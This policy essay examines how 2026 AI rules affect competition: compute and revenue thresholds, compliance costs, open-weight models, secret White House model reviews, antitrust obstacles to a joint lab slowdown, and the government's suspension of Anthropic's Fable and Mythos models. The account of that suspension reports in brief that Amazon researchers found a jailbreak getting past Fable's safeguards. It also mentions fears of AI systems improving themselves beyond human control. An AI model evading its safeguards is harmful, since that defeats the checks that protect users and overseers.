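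New York's original RAISE Act put its main duties on developers that had spent more than $5 million on one frontier model and more than $100 million in total, which could have covered a start-up with rich investors and no customers. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amended law, signed in March 2026, replaced this spending test with California's revenue test. The amendments also dropped a yearly independent audit and a ban on releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which mostly helped large developers. The new law charges those developers a fee to fund their regulator and exempts academic research at New York universities.

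The EU's AI Act could burden a small developer more than California's law could, because its computing threshold is a tenth of California's and it has no revenue test. A company with few customers must therefore test for systemic risks, reduce them and report serious incidents if it trains a large enough model. The research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above the EU threshold by June 2025, several of them from the same developers.

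The FRONTIER Act divided developers into three tiers when Trahan and Obernolte introduced it. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office shows that every developer above 10²⁶ operations would have to publish reports and disclose incidents. Those with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a safety plan and a yearly audit. Only the top tier would have to hire a licensed organisation to assess its models continuously. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, from the Canary Institute, estimates that roughly five companies would fall in that tier.

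An earlier draft of the bill covered only developers with more than $50 million in revenue, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A lab that had raised billions from investors but had nothing to sell would have been exempt. The Canary Institute gave the example of Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and put the company's value at $32 billion. The July bill removed the revenue threshold for the basic duties but kept it for the audit, so such a lab would still be exempt from the heavier requirement.

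So these rules mostly spare start-ups, as Amodei says. They might instead hurt companies that are large enough to compete with the leaders but still much smaller.

### What compliance costs

Published cost estimates mostly cover narrower duties than the newest bills would impose. In 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed making developers report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and on very large computing clusters. It expected the rule to cover at most 15 companies, which would together spend about 5,000 hours a year complying. At $200 an hour, that comes to about $67,000 a year for each company. A 2021 study for the European Commission estimated that the developer of a high-risk AI system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set up a quality management system and about €71,000 a year to maintain it.

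Independent evaluation of a frontier model would cost more. If it brought the total to $10 million a year, about twenty times the European study's highest first-year figure, that would be 0.015 percent of Anthropic's revenue but 2 percent of the revenue of a company just above California's threshold, with $501 million a year.

The cost looks smaller relative to that of building the model. Amodei said in 2024 that models then in training cost about $1 billion, so $10 million would add 1 percent. It would add 7 percent to a $140 million run, the cheapest run that would bring a company under the law at the prices assumed above. That might annoy the smaller company's investors, but it probably wouldn't stop them from funding the model.

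The French company Mistral may be the closest real example. Its annualised revenue was reportedly above $400 million in early 2026, so SB 53's heavier duties would apply if it kept growing and trained a model above the computing threshold. But SB 53 requires no independent audit, so complying probably costs far less than $10 million.

### Why the middle matters most

Trebbi and Zhang, in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, measured the share of wages that American companies spend on compliance work. The share is highest at companies with around 500 employees, where it is about 47 percent greater than at the smallest companies and 18 percent greater than at the largest. If the smallest companies spend $1.00 of every $100 in wages on compliance, 500-employee companies spend about $1.47 and the largest about $1.25.

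This partly contradicts the usual complaint that regulation burdens the smallest businesses most. A likely reason is that laws often exempt very small companies, while very large ones can spread the cost of a compliance department over more work. Mid-sized companies have neither advantage. An AI developer that has just passed $500 million in revenue may well have several hundred employees, which would put it near the peak.

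The study covers American regulation in general, so it doesn't measure what an AI law would cost. It also leaves out fees for outside auditors and sales lost to delays. But it helps show how large a $10 million compliance cost would be. The Cato Institute's summary of the research says the average company spends between 1.3 and 3.3 percent of its wage bill on compliance. A developer with 500 employees earning an average of $300,000 has a wage bill of $150 million. At 3.3 percent, it would spend about $5 million complying with all regulation, and an AI law costing another $10 million would triple that.

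Thresholds also create a jump in costs. Under the $10 million assumption, a company with $499 million in revenue could lose money by earning another $2 million, because that would take it over the threshold. It might limit its growth or sell itself to one of the leading labs, and a sale would help those labs even if nobody had planned it. Raising the threshold means the jump falls on larger companies, which can bear it more easily, but it also exempts more models. Adding duties gradually, as the FRONTIER Act's three tiers would, makes each jump smaller.

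### How thresholds age

A fixed computing threshold reaches smaller companies as computing gets cheaper. If the price halves every two years, the $140 million training run will cost $35 million in four years. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) that 45 to 148 models would exceed 10²⁶ operations by the end of 2028, and 103 to 306 would exceed the EU's threshold. Many of these will come from the same few companies, but some will probably come from developers that lawmakers did not intend to cover.

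A revenue test protects those smaller developers. The dollar test in SB 1047 would have protected them too, because the bill would never have covered a model that cost less than $100 million to train, no matter how much computing power the training used.

Dangerous models can also fall below a fixed threshold, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance was halving about every eight months. At that rate, a little over two years after a model is trained with 10²⁶ operations, a developer could match it with a tenth of the computing power. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, used only about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train V3, the base of the R1 model that alarmed American investors in January 2025. That is below the EU's threshold and about a thirtieth of California's.

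Distilling a stronger model makes this easier. The original RAISE Act covered models distilled from frontier models, but the amended version does not. The change exempts small companies that use distillation, even if the models they make with it are dangerous.

California's legislature expected these problems. SB 53 states that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks, and it requires a state department to recommend changes to the definitions every year from 2027. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have let its regulator raise the thresholds but not lower them. This would have protected small companies from a regulator that wanted more power, but it would also have left the regulator unable to respond to a cheap and dangerous model. The Canary Institute wanted the regulator to be able to lower the computing threshold instead. LawAI's *Legal Considerations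 for Defining "Frontier Model"* suggests that Congress could write a general definition and let an agency keep the technical details current.

Other proposals would rely less on computing power. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large developers rather than particular models. That would exempt most start-ups permanently, but it would miss a small company with a dangerous model. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act would define a frontier model by what it can do, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. That kind of definition could cover the small company's model, but the company might not know whether the law applied until it had paid to train the model.

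If small companies can build dangerous models, no threshold can fully protect both those companies and the public. Lawmakers who want to preserve competition will prefer a threshold based on revenue, while those who mainly fear catastrophe will prefer one based on model capabilities. A lab that supports a capability threshold may be trying to burden smaller rivals, or it may be worried about what their models can do.

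### Open-weight models

The same legal duty can affect developers of open and closed models very differently, because the developer of an open-weight model cannot withdraw it after release or stop people from removing its safeguards.

| Duty | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety plan | The developer describes its precautions | Much the same work |
| Test before release | The developer can count on its own safeguards | The developer must allow for users who remove the safeguards |
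| Report incidents | The developer can watch for misuse on its servers | The developer may learn of misuse only from others |
| Shut down a dangerous model | The developer can switch it off | The developer can switch off only its own copies |

The transparency laws in force in 2026 place fairly light demands on open models. SB 53 requires developers to report a serious incident within 15 days of discovering it, so a developer that cannot see how people use its model will have less to report, which reduces its work but leaves the public less informed. In the EU, open-source developers are exempt from some paperwork unless their model poses systemic risk.

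Testing and shutdown rules are harder on open-weight developers. For example, a regulator might approve a model only if its developer can stop people from using it to design a weapon. A closed lab could pass by blocking dangerous requests and suspending suspicious accounts, but an open-weight developer would have to remove the dangerous knowledge from the model itself or not publish it. Amodei's June 2026 testing proposal could have this effect.

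Meta and many start-ups raised this problem in 2024 when they opposed SB 1047. Meta argued that the bill would discourage companies from releasing open models that small businesses relied on. Y Combinator and a group of start-ups warned that a compulsory "kill switch" could in effect ban open development. LeCun, then at Meta, said that making developers liable for bad uses of products built on their technology would stop its development.

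The legislature answered part of the objection by limiting the shutdown duty to copies that the developer controlled. But a developer that had been careless before releasing a model could still be sued over a disaster caused with a copy it could no longer change. This risk of liability burdens open models, but the burden may be fair, because releasing a dangerous model is more serious when the developer can't withdraw it.

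Amodei has a different answer to the claim that open models threaten the leading labs. In a July 2025 interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, he called open source a "red herring" because someone still has to run large models on expensive computers. He is right about the expense, since a company serving millions of customers needs thousands of chips whether or not it paid for the model.

But a single user needs much less. Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has about a trillion parameters. Stored compactly, they take up about 500 gigabytes, which fits on a server with eight 80-gigabyte chips. At $2 per chip per hour, renting that server costs $16 an hour. Many hosting companies can also offer the same model and compete on price, which nobody can do with Claude unless Anthropic allows it. Scarce computing power therefore limits the competition from open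 models but doesn't end it. It also gives regulators the option of putting some duties on the companies that host open models for large numbers of people.

Chinese models make the dispute harder to settle, because the leading Chinese labs publish many of their weights. In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley proposed banning imports of Chinese AI technology, and other members of Congress have proposed keeping Chinese models out of federal agencies. A broad ban would remove cheap competition for OpenAI, Anthropic and American companies that publish open models, but it would hurt American start-ups that build products on Chinese models. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, estimated in 2025 that about 80 percent of start-ups using open models used Chinese ones.

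A ban also couldn't remove the copies people already have. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work, but only if the government applies them at the right points. A ban on using Chinese models in government offices is easier to enforce than a ban on downloading them, and burdens start-ups much less.

American courts may prevent the harshest rules. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) finds that recent rulings have left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) says it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but that any licensing system should include free-speech protections. A law making open source illegal, which is what critics fear most, would therefore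 be hard to put into effect in the United States even if a lab wanted it.

### Permission without a licensing law

Since June 2026 the most important American restrictions on releasing models have come from the White House and the Commerce Department rather than Congress. President Trump's executive order of 2 June invited developers to show the government their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it did not authorise compulsory licensing. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models.

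OpenAI then launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June as a limited preview, at the government's request. The Next Web (2026) reported that about 20 government-approved partners received it. Altman called the change "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had allowed OpenAI to launch the model fully. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve private companies' releases, according to ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

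Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress calls this de facto licensing, meaning that no law requires permission but developers wait for it anyway. He argued in August that the export controls on Anthropic were an implicit threat to every other lab. His October Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), applies the same description to the review framework that the White House completed at the start of August but did not publish. The pressure on developers has continued, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House task force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

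The framework applies to closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose national security risks, but sources told Axios that it does not clearly define either term. The exact threshold is classified, and officials share it with developers only "as appropriate", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

The largest labs helped shape these rules. The White House reportedly sent a draft to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which jointly submitted edits, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *White House Moves Toward Voluntary AI Model Review Framework* (2026). Accounts differ on how much the White House included smaller companies. Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) says "a variety of smaller companies" attended the August briefing, while The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI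 models are secret* cites a Semafor report that the White House generally left smaller and open-source developers out of its discussions.

More than 25 organisations, from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right, asked the White House to publish the framework. They argued that secrecy could entrench the most powerful labs. The government has a reason to keep the tests secret, since publishing them would help an enemy find what they miss. But it could still publish who must take part, who decides and how long a review lasts.

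Unwritten rules are likely to favour companies with government contacts more than a written law would. A new company planning a large training run can read SB 53 and tell its investors what the law will require. Without a written rule, it can't tell them whether an official will consider its model state-of-the-art, or whether a review will take two weeks or two months, while OpenAI can ask the officials. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins* cites a similar warning from Neil Chilson that informal decisions can be worse than formal regulation because they favour insiders. A published rule also gives a company that thinks an official has treated it unfairly a stronger basis for a court challenge. *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (Heath, 2026) criticised the June order for avoiding ordinary rulemaking and accountability to the courts.

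But the framework also burdens the leading labs in ways that their smaller rivals escape. A lab that submits a model may have to wait up to 30 days and limit its own employees' use of it in the meantime. Axios's sources expected many companies with less advanced systems to fall outside the framework, and those companies could use the month to catch up. The framework also excludes open models. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that some people think this helps open developers by sparing them the review, while others fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have the government's approval.

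Contacts with officials do not guarantee good treatment, either. Anthropic had far more access than any start-up, yet it faced the harshest restriction in June. Informal approval favours companies that the administration likes, which may not be the largest. The trade association for leading AI companies told Politico that there was "a real need for a formal process", which suggests that the informal one does not suit its members.

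The effect on competition is still mostly a prediction. The evidence would be stronger if a smaller company had waited much longer than OpenAI's twelve days for a similar model, or had lost customers because its model had no government review. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would replace the current arrangement with written rules requiring approval before release. Small developers could then read the rules, but any that trained an advanced model would need a licence too.

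## Whether an agreed slowdown would work as a cartel

The laws discussed so far would restrain the labs, but in 2026 the labs also began to talk about jointly restraining themselves. Competitors who agree to hold back their products form a cartel, which American law usually forbids. If fear of AI persuaded Congress to make an exception, the labs would gain a privilege that few industries have.

### The proposals

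On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading labs published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, notes that they did not ask any company to slow down yet. A copy of the list saved that day, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

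Amodei's September essay turned the idea into a plan with three steps:

1. Every frontier lab gives outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress", with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China, and work out how to verify them.

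Amodei worried most about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors faster than people can learn to control them. He did not want to halt training. According to Erickson's column in The Patriot Post, Altman promised within a day that OpenAI would also admit evaluators.

On 29 September President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The White House was considering making it binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Amodei welcomed it because it recommended steps similar to his embedded evaluators. But the accord was hardly a slowdown. Basu (2026) summed up its terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating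 ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

In his November sequel, Amodei proposed legally requiring labs to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic adopted its own 14-day wait and delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei still called a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

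### Why competition law is an obstacle

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that courts judge most agreements between competitors by a "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they condemn a few kinds of agreement as illegal "per se", whatever the companies' reasons. Agreements to limit output are usually illegal per se, and a joint pause looks very much like such an agreement.

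The labs might lose even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault" on the policy of the Sherman Act, because Congress had already decided that competition serves the public. An AI lab that claimed competition makes AI too dangerous would be making a similar argument. Felstead concedes that a court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks, which fall mostly on people who are neither buyers nor sellers.

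The legal risk depends on the design. Felstead examines a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a lab whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it, and other labs stop work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. The scheme has several versions:

- If each lab decides for itself whether to stop, the legal risk is small, because there is no agreement.
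- If each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses, the arrangement is easier to defend. But one lab's failure still stops another lab's work.
- If the labs sign a formal agreement with each other, a court could find it illegal per se.

The features that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments, verification and penalties for cheating, would also help a plaintiff prove that an illegal agreement exists. A lab that lost the lawsuit could owe three times the damage it caused. Felstead therefore thinks Anthropic's lawyers may have good reason to advise against a joint pause.

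### The cartel charge

Sacks told the labs to stop pretending that antitrust law "has to be suspended so you can form a cartel". Erickson quotes him in a column and finds the best evidence in Amodei's essay, which says that "for antitrust reasons" it would help if the government mediated the labs' discussions or at least made them possible. Erickson concludes that Amodei knows such discussions would otherwise be illegal. On the left, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse".

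Amodei's remark is weak evidence of intent, because a company would ask for government involvement whether it wanted to obey the law or to get official protection for a cartel. The Civil Aeronautics Board gave airlines such protection for forty years.

Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a better objection because it doesn't depend on bad faith. Karpf thinks Amodei believes what he writes. But Anthropic is winning the race, and Karpf argues that the leading company should not set the pace, since its interests will influence even its good intentions. He says all of Amodei's proposals happen to benefit Anthropic, and he expects the company to revise them if they hinder it.

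Karpf also doubts that embedded evaluators could hold the labs to an agreement. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors have power because the government requires banks to admit them. Evaluators who earn a fifth of what the lab's employees earn will eventually apply for jobs at the lab. Karpf instead compares the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed. If he is right, weak evaluators might let a lab cheat or let the labs prolong the slowdown after the danger has passed.

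### Who would gain

Whether a slowdown would help the leading lab depends on what the labs agree to limit. Suppose the leader is four months ahead of a follower, both improve at the same speed, and an agreement lasts six months. The four-month gap is Erickson's estimate of how far Meta's open models trail the best closed ones, and the other figures are invented.

| What the labs agree to | Gap at the end | Who gains |
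|---|---|---|
| Nobody trains a better model than it already has | Four months | The leader keeps its position |
| Nobody goes beyond the leader's present level | None | The follower catches up after four months |
| Nobody uses more than a set amount of computing power on a model | Depends on how well each lab uses it | The most efficient lab |
| Everyone waits before using a new model for AI research | Probably smaller | Labs that rely least on their own models |

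A freeze protects a leader whose follower is catching up, but it hurts a leader that is pulling away. In the first case, the follower would take ten months to match the leader's present model instead of four, and the leader could go on selling the best model all that time.

A ceiling on the most capable models would restrict the leader first, so it would close the gap that Erickson accuses the labs of trying to keep open. It is also closest to the form of pacing that Amodei said in August he preferred. The critics would have a much stronger case if the labs' final terms also held back companies below the ceiling.

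A limit on computing power removes the advantage of owning more chips. If one lab needs half as much computing power as another to get the same result, a limit of 10²⁶ operations still lets it build what its rival would need 2 × 10²⁶ to build. Such a limit also wouldn't stop progress. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power needed for a given result halves every eight months. At that rate, labs could get nearly three times as much from the same computing power after a year.

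The speed limit in Amodei's sequel is harder to judge. The lab with the best model has the most to lose from waiting to use it. But if followers must wait as long with their weaker models, the rule may only slow everyone down.

All the labs could also gain together, whoever is ahead, because racing is expensive. Suppose two labs share $100 billion in yearly revenue equally, and each spends $30 billion on developing better models. If a lab cuts that spending in half while its rival doesn't, it loses half its customers to the rival. Each lab's revenue minus its development spending would then be:

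| | Rival keeps racing | Rival slows down |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab keeps racing** | $20 billion | $45 billion |
| **Lab slows down** | $10 billion | $35 billion |

Each lab earns more by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and earn $20 billion each. If they could trust each other to slow down, each would earn $35 billion. Their customers would pay the same but wait longer for better models, the harm that antitrust law exists to prevent.

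This shared gain fits the labs' behaviour better than a plot by the leader does. Karpf notes that Altman and Elon Musk, who run two of Anthropic's rivals, responded favourably to Amodei's plan. They would have had little reason to welcome it if it only kept them behind. But they might have welcomed it because they share Amodei's fears, so we can't tell from their reaction whether the motive was money or safety.

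The real savings could be much smaller than in the example. The labs might spend the money to compete in other ways, as the airlines did when they could not compete on fares. Investors have also paid for rapid growth, and Axios estimated in July that about 40 percent of the stock market was tied to hopes for AI. An agreement restrains only the companies that join it, so Chinese labs and other outsiders could keep improving and take customers from the members. Members seeking either safety or profit would therefore want outsiders to face the same limits.

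### Why the labs say they cannot slow down alone

The payoff table also supports the labs' main reply, that a lab slowing down alone will be overtaken. Anthropic argued in June that pausing alone "would change who the front-runner is" without giving society any more control, and that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least careful developers catch up. Felstead cites a 2023 open letter that asked every lab to stop training its most powerful systems for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused.

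*Racing to Ruin*, a theoretical paper that Clark (2026) describes in *Import AI 468*, models two companies whose technology becomes more likely to cause a disaster as it advances. A disaster would permanently wipe out both companies' profits. If each company can observe the other's progress precisely enough, both eventually stop. This supports Amodei's emphasis on evaluators, though ordinary cartels also work better when their members can catch each other cheating.

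The labs' reply is only partly true. Anthropic adopted its 14-day wait and its six-week delay alone, so it could evidently tolerate some slowing. It wants the law to require a wait at least four times as long as its own, and the difference shows roughly how much longer it would wait if its rivals had to do the same.

Some people outside the industry also want the labs to coordinate. In September a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) urged them to negotiate a pacing framework that third parties could verify, because government might act too slowly. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) would give the decision to a citizens' assembly independent of the labs and national governments. That would answer Karpf's objection, but the assembly would still need a government to enforce its decisions.

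### What would separate a safety agreement from a cartel

A bill in Congress would create an antitrust exemption. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (Schiff and Banks, 2026) on 23 July. It would let companies share information about serious AI dangers, including weapons, attacks on infrastructure and loss of human control. It would also let them agree to delay or limit the training, use or release of AI to reduce those dangers. They would have to notify the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division first, but would not need approval.

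The senators presented the bill mainly as a defence against Chinese spying. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) describes shared information and "defensive measures" but does not mention agreements to slow down. The bill's supporters include Google and the safety group Encode AI, which helped organise the July statement. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had also tried to put a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defence bill.

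Five safeguards would make it much harder for the labs to use a safety agreement as a cartel. The Senate bill is weak on most of them.

| Safeguard | Why it matters | What the Senate bill does |
|---|---|---|
| Government supervision | Someone other than the labs judges whether the danger justifies the limit | Requires notice, and lets the Attorney General go to court |
| Published terms | Customers and rivals can see what the labs agreed | Keeps the notices secret |
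| Open membership | Members cannot turn the agreement into a private seal of approval | Does not require it |
| An end date | The limit cannot outlast the danger | Sets none |
| No discussion of prices | The labs cannot use safety meetings to fix prices | Bans it explicitly only for information sharing |

The announcement says that the bill "explicitly prohibits" price-fixing, but the ban in the text applies only to the part about sharing information. The bill instead applies a test of purpose to agreements to slow down. Companies that are sued must prove that they acted in good faith and that no more than an "insubstantial" part of what they did had another purpose. That would rule out open price-fixing, but it would be much less useful against labs that sincerely feared AI and also saved billions by slowing down, because the test depends on intent, not profit. A court would have to decide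 the labs' motives, which their critics and defenders have argued over since 2023.

An earlier House version, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Latta, 2026), would have given the government more control. It would also have required notice to the Federal Trade Commission, and it would have removed companies' immunity if either agency found they were acting in bad faith or unreasonably harming competition. Labs might hesitate to rely on an exemption that officials could take away, but the risk of losing it is a reasonable condition for permission to do something normally illegal.

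The history of the airlines shows that supervision alone does not prevent a cartel, so the supervisor should decide only whether a model is dangerous. The labs also needn't meet to compare plans. An independent evaluator could collect the information and tell each lab only whether it had to stop, so that no lab learned a rival's prices or release dates.

Many antitrust experts would prefer no antitrust exemption. The most common answer in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), an informal poll of specialists, was that existing law is adequate but guidance from the antitrust agencies would help. One respondent recalled a "long history" of industries using safety as an excuse for standards that hurt competition. Another noted that an agency can withdraw outdated guidance more easily than Congress can repeal a law. But guidance might not reassure the labs enough, because state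 attorneys general and private plaintiffs could still sue.

Felstead prefers a law that would require labs to stop when their models reach specified levels of danger. Companies that obey such a law are not conspiring, so they would need no antitrust exemption. Amodei's November legislative proposals move in this direction. They would leave Congress to choose between a freeze and a ceiling, though the labs would certainly lobby over the choice.

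## What public fear has brought the labs and cost them

Public fear might bring the labs an antitrust exemption in the future. They have already made and lost a good deal of money as the public has grown more afraid, though it is often hard to tell how much of those gains and losses came from fear.

### Revenue and valuation

Anthropic warns about AI more than any other lab and has prospered. Investors valued it at $965 billion in May 2026. Kahn reports that its annualized revenue was $47 billion that month and $65 billion by August, more than seven times the rate at the end of 2025.

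This does not show that warnings sell AI. Anthropic has warned about AI's dangers since its founding in 2021, so the warnings alone can't explain why its sales took off in 2026. Kahn attributes part of the growth to strong demand for Anthropic's coding tools, which customers can judge by trying them. Nvidia, whose chief executive scoffs at talk of an AI takeover, became the first company worth $5 trillion in October 2025, so investors evidently don't need to fear AI to put money into it.

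Customer surveys could help settle the question. In 2025 Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, surveyed about 150 people who choose AI models for companies and found that they mostly switched models to get better performance. A warning may convince buyers that a model performs well, but the survey did not test that. Economists could also check whether a lab's share price beat the market on days when it issued a warning. They can't do this for the Mythos announcement, because Anthropic's shares did not trade publicly in April 2026.

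Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) suggests a more indirect benefit, that Anthropic's reputation for safety is an asset investors can put a price on. A bank nervous about AI may well prefer the supplier it considers most careful. If so, Anthropic gains from fear only while people trust it more than its rivals.

The best evidence that a warning created demand comes from Mythos. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that foreign governments and businesses were "clamoring for access" so they could find flaws in their software before hackers did. Anthropic began with 12 partners and added about 40 American software companies. It later won US approval for a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, but expanding abroad soon got it into trouble.

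### Government contracts

Public fear of AI has brought Anthropic little government business. In July 2025 the Pentagon offered contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, although the companies differed greatly in how much they warned about AI.

Anthropic then lost its place as a Pentagon supplier. The Pentagon wanted to use its models for "any lawful purpose", and Anthropic insisted on exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The administration told every federal agency to stop using the models and labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which it had never done to an American company. EFF, a digital rights group, says the sanctions would have cost Anthropic hundreds of millions of dollars if a court had not suspended them. In October 2026 the Pentagon's technology chief still ruled out Anthropic's return (Stan,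 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). This dispute was about the terms of a contract, so it is weak evidence of how public fear has harmed the labs.

### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of its Mythos model with safeguards intended to make it fit for public release. The next day Amodei published his essay calling for the government to have the power to block dangerous models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse him of trying to lock in Anthropic's dominance. On 12 June the government blocked Anthropic's models.

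Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, and they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every lab's models.

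The following day, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Just after 5 p.m., a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required government approval before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the requirement covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no way to check its users' nationality, and by 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

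Officials gave several reasons besides the jailbreak. One told Axios (*They screwed us*, 2026) that Anthropic had known a jailbreak was possible and "took the wrong fork" at every opportunity. Another said, in a Politico report quoted by IAPP, that officials had begged Anthropic for hours to cooperate and used export controls only as "a last resort". The White House had threatened controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that Mythos had reached a foreign company with alleged ties to the Chinese Communist Party. Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to the approved list of 111, and the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency controls before Fable came out.

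In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was essentially asking Fable to read some software and fix its flaws, and that it had revealed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic said it still wanted the government to have a blocking power, but under a law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A Wall Street Journal reporter told Sy and Hudgins of PBS that many security experts who saw Amazon's report thought the government had overreacted.

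Talks reached an impasse on 16 June. Later that week President Trump told Axios (2026) that he had considered Anthropic a national security threat "a week ago, maybe", but no longer did. On 26 June the government let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, cooperate with the government on future models and report malicious use. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

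### Whether the warnings invited the ban

The newsletter writer SE Gyges thinks Anthropic got exactly what it asked for. *Did Anthropic Ask For This?* (Gyges, 2026) compares the order with Amodei's essay clause by clause. The essay said the government should be able to block a model if a third party found an unacceptable risk in one of four areas, including cybersecurity. In this case, Amazon was the third party and the risk was in cybersecurity. Amodei had also asked for protection against arbitrary decisions, which Gyges says the courts provide.

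The comparison is clever but stretches the essay's meaning. Amodei wanted qualified testers, whereas Amazon was an investor that also builds its own models. A lawsuit also offers little protection against a 90-minute deadline. The essay can't have been the original cause, since the security agency wanted controls before he published it.

The announcement of Mythos in April is a more plausible cause. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) calls Mythos "the first model to trigger panic" in Washington, and the Center for American Progress traces the June executive order to Mythos. An administration official told Politico that a company can't say its product "might destroy the world" and "then not expect the government to be involved". Jon Decker of the advocacy group American Commitment quotes the official in the Washington Examiner's *How Anthropic’s ‘destroy the world’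 doomerism backfired on America* (2026).

Others suspected the order was revenge for the Pentagon dispute. Brown (2026), in *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model*, finds it odd that the government considered Fable too dangerous for citizens of allied countries but safe for every American. The day after the order, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth boasted that expelling Anthropic from the Pentagon had been right.

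But revenge can't explain why the White House asked OpenAI two weeks later to limit GPT-5.6, because it was on much better terms with OpenAI than with Anthropic. The models' hacking ability probably mattered most, and the government would have discovered it eventually without Anthropic's help. The warnings made officials pay attention sooner, though they were also less patient with Anthropic because of the quarrels.

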